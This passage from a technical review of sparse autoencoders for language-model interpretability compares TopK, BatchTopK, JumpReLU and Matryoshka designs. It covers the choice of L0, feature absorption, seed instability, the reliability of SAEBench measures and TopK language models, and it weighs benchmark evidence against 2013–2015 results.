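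This work gives a second reason for Makhzani and Frey's schedule of starting with a large k and lowering it. Lowering L0 from 20 to 11 during training still led to the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 left many features wrong. In 2013, starting with a large k kept units alive. It may also prevent units from mixing features early in training in ways that later training can't undo.

The true number of active features in a language model is unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used an indirect measure, the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs of atoms. This average rises when many atoms contain some of the same feature. On the synthetic data, it was lowest at the true L0. They then trained BatchTopK autoencoders with 32,768 units on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using 500 million tokens for each autoencoder. In both models, the similarity rose sharply when L0 fell below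 about 200. On a benchmark of more than 100 tasks, classifiers that used only a few units also worked best at an L0 of around 200. Many public autoencoders have an L0 below 100, even for large models.

The figure of 200 is less certain than the synthetic results. At one layer of Gemma, the overlap hardly changed over a wide range of higher L0 values, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend the measure mainly for ruling out an L0 that is clearly too low. There may also be no single correct L0 for all units. At an L0 of 750, some units seemed active too often and others not often enough. JumpReLU gives each unit its own threshold, which may be why its units made better classifiers than BatchTopK's when L0 was high.

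Measuring the overlap at different values of L0 requires training a separate autoencoder for each value. Direct control of sparsity does not remove the need for this search, although it was supposed to. It makes the search more orderly, because each run has exactly or nearly the sparsity the researcher chose.

### Too few and too many active units

The same two errors were possible in every period, with similar but not identical effects:

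| Data | Too few active units | Too many active units |
|---|---|---|
| Images, 2013 | Atoms resemble whole digits | Atoms are dots and short fragments |
| Images, 2015 | Atoms are too global or too rare to serve as parts | Atoms are local and fit almost any image |
| Language models, 2024 | Reconstruction is poor | Some units are active on a large share of tokens |
| Synthetic data, 2025 | Every atom mixes correlated features | Some atoms mix features |

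A whole digit is a mixture of correlated features, the strokes that often occur together. With k = 10, the autoencoder has too few active atoms to represent every stroke separately, so an atom that combines several strokes reduces the error more than an atom for a single stroke would. The synthetic experiments therefore offer an explanation for what Makhzani and Frey saw in their pictures. Such merging is much harder to notice in language models, where nobody can look at an atom and see its parts.

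The errors look less alike when the limit on active units is loose. Dots are too small to mean much, while dense units respond to too many inputs. Both probably arise because many different dictionaries can reconstruct the data well under a loose limit, so sparsity does little to favour one over another.

In 2013, researchers could choose the best k by comparing the classifier's error rates. On NORB, a collection of toy photographs, the error was 9.5% with k = 75, 8.6% with k = 150 and 10.4% with k = 200. For language-model autoencoders, the best k depends on the measure of quality. Gao and colleagues found that increasing k made units harder to explain with simple token patterns, but improved their performance on the 61 classification tasks up to a point.

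### From useful codes to readable units

In 2013 and 2015, researchers evaluated the features with classifiers that could use every active unit. Such a classifier can combine a hundred units that mean nothing individually, so a code can do well on this test without having the readable units that researchers now want.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, compared modern designs on a wide range of tests. They trained over 200 autoencoders of seven designs on Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 units and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. (The comparison is not fully independent, because Neel Nanda worked on both BatchTopK and SAEBench.) Eight measures covered four abilities:

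- **Reconstruction:** how well the language model still predicts text when it uses the autoencoder's output.
- **Interpretability:** how well another language model can describe a unit and then predict which texts activate it.
- **Concept detection:** how well one or a few units identify a known concept, and how often a unit misses cases that it should cover.
- **Disentanglement:** whether changing the units for one concept leaves other concepts alone. For example, one test tries to make the model place Paris in Japan while still knowing that Parisians speak French.

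The reconstruction results support the claims made in 2024. At L0 values below 100, BatchTopK did best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU and then ReLU. Between 100 and 500, most designs were about equal, though ReLU still lagged. The advantage of the top-k rules is therefore largest at the low L0 values that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect produce mixtures.

Other measures ranked the designs differently. At typical L0 values, Matryoshka BatchTopK was the best design on five of the eight measures, although it reconstructed worse than BatchTopK and TopK. It uses BatchTopK's selection rule but trains nested dictionaries, so a small group of units has to reconstruct the input on its own. This encourages the small group to learn general features and leaves details to the larger groups.

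In one of the tests closest to the goal of readable units, a classifier has to recognize a concept from a single unit. ReLU autoencoders with about 65,000 units and an L0 above 200 scored highest. The differences were small, but they don't support the idea that a design with lower reconstruction error also has better individual units.

### General units with gaps

Absorption remains a problem for both TopK and BatchTopK. For example, a unit for words that begin with S may stay off for the word "short" because a more specific unit for "short" is active and its atom already includes the direction for the initial S. One active unit then represents both features, which leaves room in the sparsity budget for another unit. Someone looking at the first unit's strongest examples would conclude that it detects words beginning with S and would not notice the words it misses.

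SAEBench measures absorption by comparing units with a classifier trained to recognize first letters. When the classifier recognizes a letter but the main unit for that letter does not respond, SAEBench checks whether other units respond in its place. Absorption worsened in every design as the dictionaries grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 units, although only slightly in Matryoshka. Gao and colleagues had found that their measures of quality generally improved with more units, but none of those measures tested for absorption.

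A higher L0 reduced absorption, as expected if units merge concepts when few can be active. It also improved reconstruction, but lower values often made units easier to interpret. Karvonen and colleagues recommend an L0 between 50 and 150 as a compromise. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend about 200, based on the overlap between atoms and on classification with a few units. The two recommendations differ partly because they reflect different goals.

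### Comparisons with simpler methods

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether autoencoder units help to train classifiers under difficult conditions. According to Chanin's summary in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), classifiers based on the units did worse than plain logistic regression when labelled examples were scarce, when some labels were wrong, and when the test data differed from the training data. A ready-made set of concepts should be especially useful in these conditions. Chanin also reports that Google DeepMind found the same weakness on a safety-related classification task. Other researchers found that prompting a model, or using the average difference between two groups of activations, steered its behaviour better than autoencoder units did.

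This differs sharply from the 2013 results, in which replacing raw pixels with k-sparse features cut the error rate of logistic regression from 7.20% to 1.35% on MNIST and from 23% to 8.6% on NORB. The inputs help explain the difference. Pixels are a poor basis for a linear classifier, whereas a language model's activations already reflect extensive learning. An autoencoder has much less to add to them and may lose information because its reconstruction is imperfect.

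Researchers who still see value in these autoencoders have three main replies. One, from Barez and colleagues, is that they are tools for exploring which features exist. A supervised method is more direct for someone who already knows the concept and has labelled examples. This division of labour is reasonable, but it removes the most straightforward test of success, since there is no list of unknown features to check the results against.

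Another reply is that the autoencoders in these tests may have had the wrong settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that a low L0 contributes to the disappointing steering results, because amplifying a mixed unit pushes the model towards several concepts at once, in combinations that never occurred in its training. They did not test this explanation in steering experiments.

The third reply is that an autoencoder's units are still much better than the model's own neurons when a classifier can use only one or a few. In SAEBench, all the autoencoders significantly outperformed the best individual entries of Gemma's residual stream, which scored 0.65. An autoencoder may lose information overall, but it concentrates what it keeps about a concept in fewer units, which makes single units readable.

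### Different seeds and random atoms

If an autoencoder discovers the features that a language model uses, training it again should give mostly the same dictionary. According to Chanin's summary of a study by Paulo and Belrose, autoencoders that differed only in their random seed shared only about 30% of their features. Barez and colleagues report that frequent features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare or context-dependent ones vary a lot. Broad groups of related features may also be more stable than single units. Barez and colleagues recommend presenting a dictionary as one valid approximate description of the activations rather than as the model's true features.

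The instability also affects comparisons between designs. If two TopK autoencoders trained with different seeds differ more from each other than a TopK autoencoder differs from a JumpReLU one, comparing one run of each design reveals little about the activation functions. Barez and colleagues note that few published comparisons have accounted for this rigorously.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about whether the atoms need training at all. Its experiments include a TopK autoencoder with an L0 of 160 on Gemma 2 2B. One version kept the atoms at their random starting values and trained only the encoder, another kept the encoder fixed, and a third trained the atoms under a soft restriction. All three were competitive with the fully trained autoencoder on the study's measures, as were similar versions of BatchTopK and JumpReLU. TopK had recovered features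 well on synthetic data, but this advantage did not carry over to the real model.

Similar results appeared in 2011, when Coates and Ng's random dictionaries and the untrained version of sparse filtering classified images almost as well as trained features. In both periods, scores on a test of usefulness owed much to the encoding step and little to the learned atoms. This was merely surprising for classification, but it is a bigger problem for interpretability, because an atom that stays at a random starting direction can't be a discovery about the language model. The result may also mean that the tests don't distinguish good atoms from random ones.

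### How reliable the tests are

Chanin examined six of SAEBench's measures of general quality, including a newer version of the classification test that uses 113 data sets instead of five. He ran each measure five times on the same autoencoder, tracked its score as other autoencoders trained, and compared it with known features in synthetic data where possible.

Two measures failed, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. The first trains a classifier on biased examples, such as ones in which profession and gender are always linked, and then removes the units for gender to see whether the bias disappears. The second removes the units for one category and checks whether only the classifier for that category gets worse. In some settings, both scores fell as training progressed, which would imply that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. On synthetic data,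 the first measure gave a perfect autoencoder, built from the true features, a lower score than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin advises against using either measure.

Matryoshka won on five SAEBench measures, including both of these. Its lead therefore depends on the other three: absorption, the Paris-type test, and classification from a few units. Chanin did not audit the absorption measure, because it diagnoses a specific failure rather than measuring general quality.

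The larger classification test was the most reliable of those Chanin audited. With five units, it can detect an accuracy difference of 0.008 between two autoencoders, and it separated BatchTopK from Matryoshka well. But when Chanin trained four variants of Matryoshka with three seeds each, only seven of 34 scores differed between variants by clearly more than chance, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Reconstruction error is the most precise way to compare similar designs, but it can favour mixtures when L0 is too low.

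Classification accuracy can also be near perfect when the dictionary is inaccurate, just as reconstruction error can be low. In the synthetic experiments, almost every trained autoencoder identified single features with more than 99% accuracy when the classifier could use 16 units. Yet the average similarity between their atoms and the true features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, where 1 is a perfect match.

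*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (July 2026) compares autoencoders by what their units contribute to the model's output, rather than by these measures. It examines units that respond to one particular token and scores the model's dependence on each by a change in rank. For 627 pairs of units matched by token, the score was 278 for BatchTopK and 196 for the JumpReLU autoencoders in Google's Gemma Scope collection. In a controlled comparison of 142 matched tokens, however, TopK scored 200 and JumpReLU 311. The differences are statistically significant but modest, and BatchTopK's advantage over Gemma Scope does not extend to TopK.

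### Competition inside the language model

In 2013, the top-k rule was part of the network whose features people wanted to use. OpenAI's autoencoder applies the rule to the activations of an already trained language model. *TopK Language Models*, by Takahashi and colleagues, returns to the 2013 arrangement by building the rule into the language model itself. It cites Makhzani and Frey's 2015 paper as an earlier example of sparse activations.

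The motive for building sparsity into the language model is a weakness of every separate autoencoder. If the autoencoder has no unit for the Golden Gate Bridge, for example, either the language model has no such feature or the autoencoder failed to find it, and there is no easy way to tell which. Built-in sparsity removes this ambiguity because the model itself uses the sparse activations. There is also no reconstruction error and no second network whose dictionary could change with the seed.

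The researchers trained models with the Llama architecture on about 20 billion tokens. Each layer except the last two keeps only its 64 largest activations out of 1,024 or 2,048. In the wider models this is about 3%, close to the 2.5% of units that won in the best MNIST autoencoder. But unlike overcomplete dictionaries, these layers have to represent everything with the model's ordinary number of dimensions, which the researchers widened only moderately to compensate for the sparsity.

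Individual neurons became more selective. The researchers measured this using the entropy of each neuron's activity over the vocabulary, which is lower when a neuron responds to fewer tokens. Average entropy was about 6 to 7 in the sparse layers, compared with roughly 8 to 9.5 in most layers of ordinary models. Part of this reduction follows from the design, since a neuron in the wider models can be active on only about 3% of tokens on average. A second measure, based on the similarity of the tokens that activate a neuron most, also fell, from about 4.3 to between 3.0 and 3.7, which is better evidence that the neurons respond to related words.

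Researchers can follow a neuron's development because it keeps its position from layer to layer and throughout training. One neuron began to respond selectively to the word "work" in the lower layers during the first 1,000 training steps, and later did so in almost every layer. Researchers can't do this directly with a separate autoencoder, because one trained on a later version of the model may arrange its units differently.

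Amplifying a single neuron changed the topic of the model's text, but the result was sometimes incoherent. Amplifying the neuron for numbers produced a string of number words with hardly any grammar. Amplifying the "work" neuron produced a repetitive story about a power plant and its engine that soon stopped making sense. The paper shows four examples and does not report how often steering succeeds.

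The sparse models were also noticeably worse at language. These are the results for the largest models, with 24 layers and 2,048 dimensions:

| Test | Ordinary model | TopK model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out text (lower is better) | 9.33 | 11.63 | |
| LAMBADA, predicting a passage's last word | 38.8% | 35.1% | Near 0% |
| ARC-Easy, school science questions | 64.1% | 32.6% | About 25% |
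| ARC-Challenge, harder science questions | 29.5% | 21.4% | About 25% |
| HellaSwag, choosing a plausible continuation | 37.5% | 27.9% | 25% |
| OpenBookQA, elementary science | 25.4% | 27.8% | 25% |
| WinoGrande, working out what a pronoun refers to | 53.2% | 52.3% | 50% |

The paper describes the differences in accuracy as "just a few points" and concludes that the top-k rule does not materially harm performance, but the scores do not support this. The TopK model matched the ordinary one on OpenBookQA and WinoGrande, but both were close to guessing there. On ARC-Easy, where the ordinary model had clearly learned something, the TopK model was half as accurate and lost most of the ordinary model's lead over chance.

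Perplexity, which measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, gives an idea of how much TopK reduces performance. An ordinary model of the same width with only eight layers reached 11.22, slightly better than the TopK model with 24 layers. Choosing k is again a compromise between sparsity and performance. In the smallest models, perplexity fell from 18.75 with k = 8 to 16.13 with k = 64, but the ordinary version reached 14.67. An autoencoder leaves the language model's abilities intact when used only to observe it, whereas a TopK language model's sparsity reduces its performance whenever it runs.
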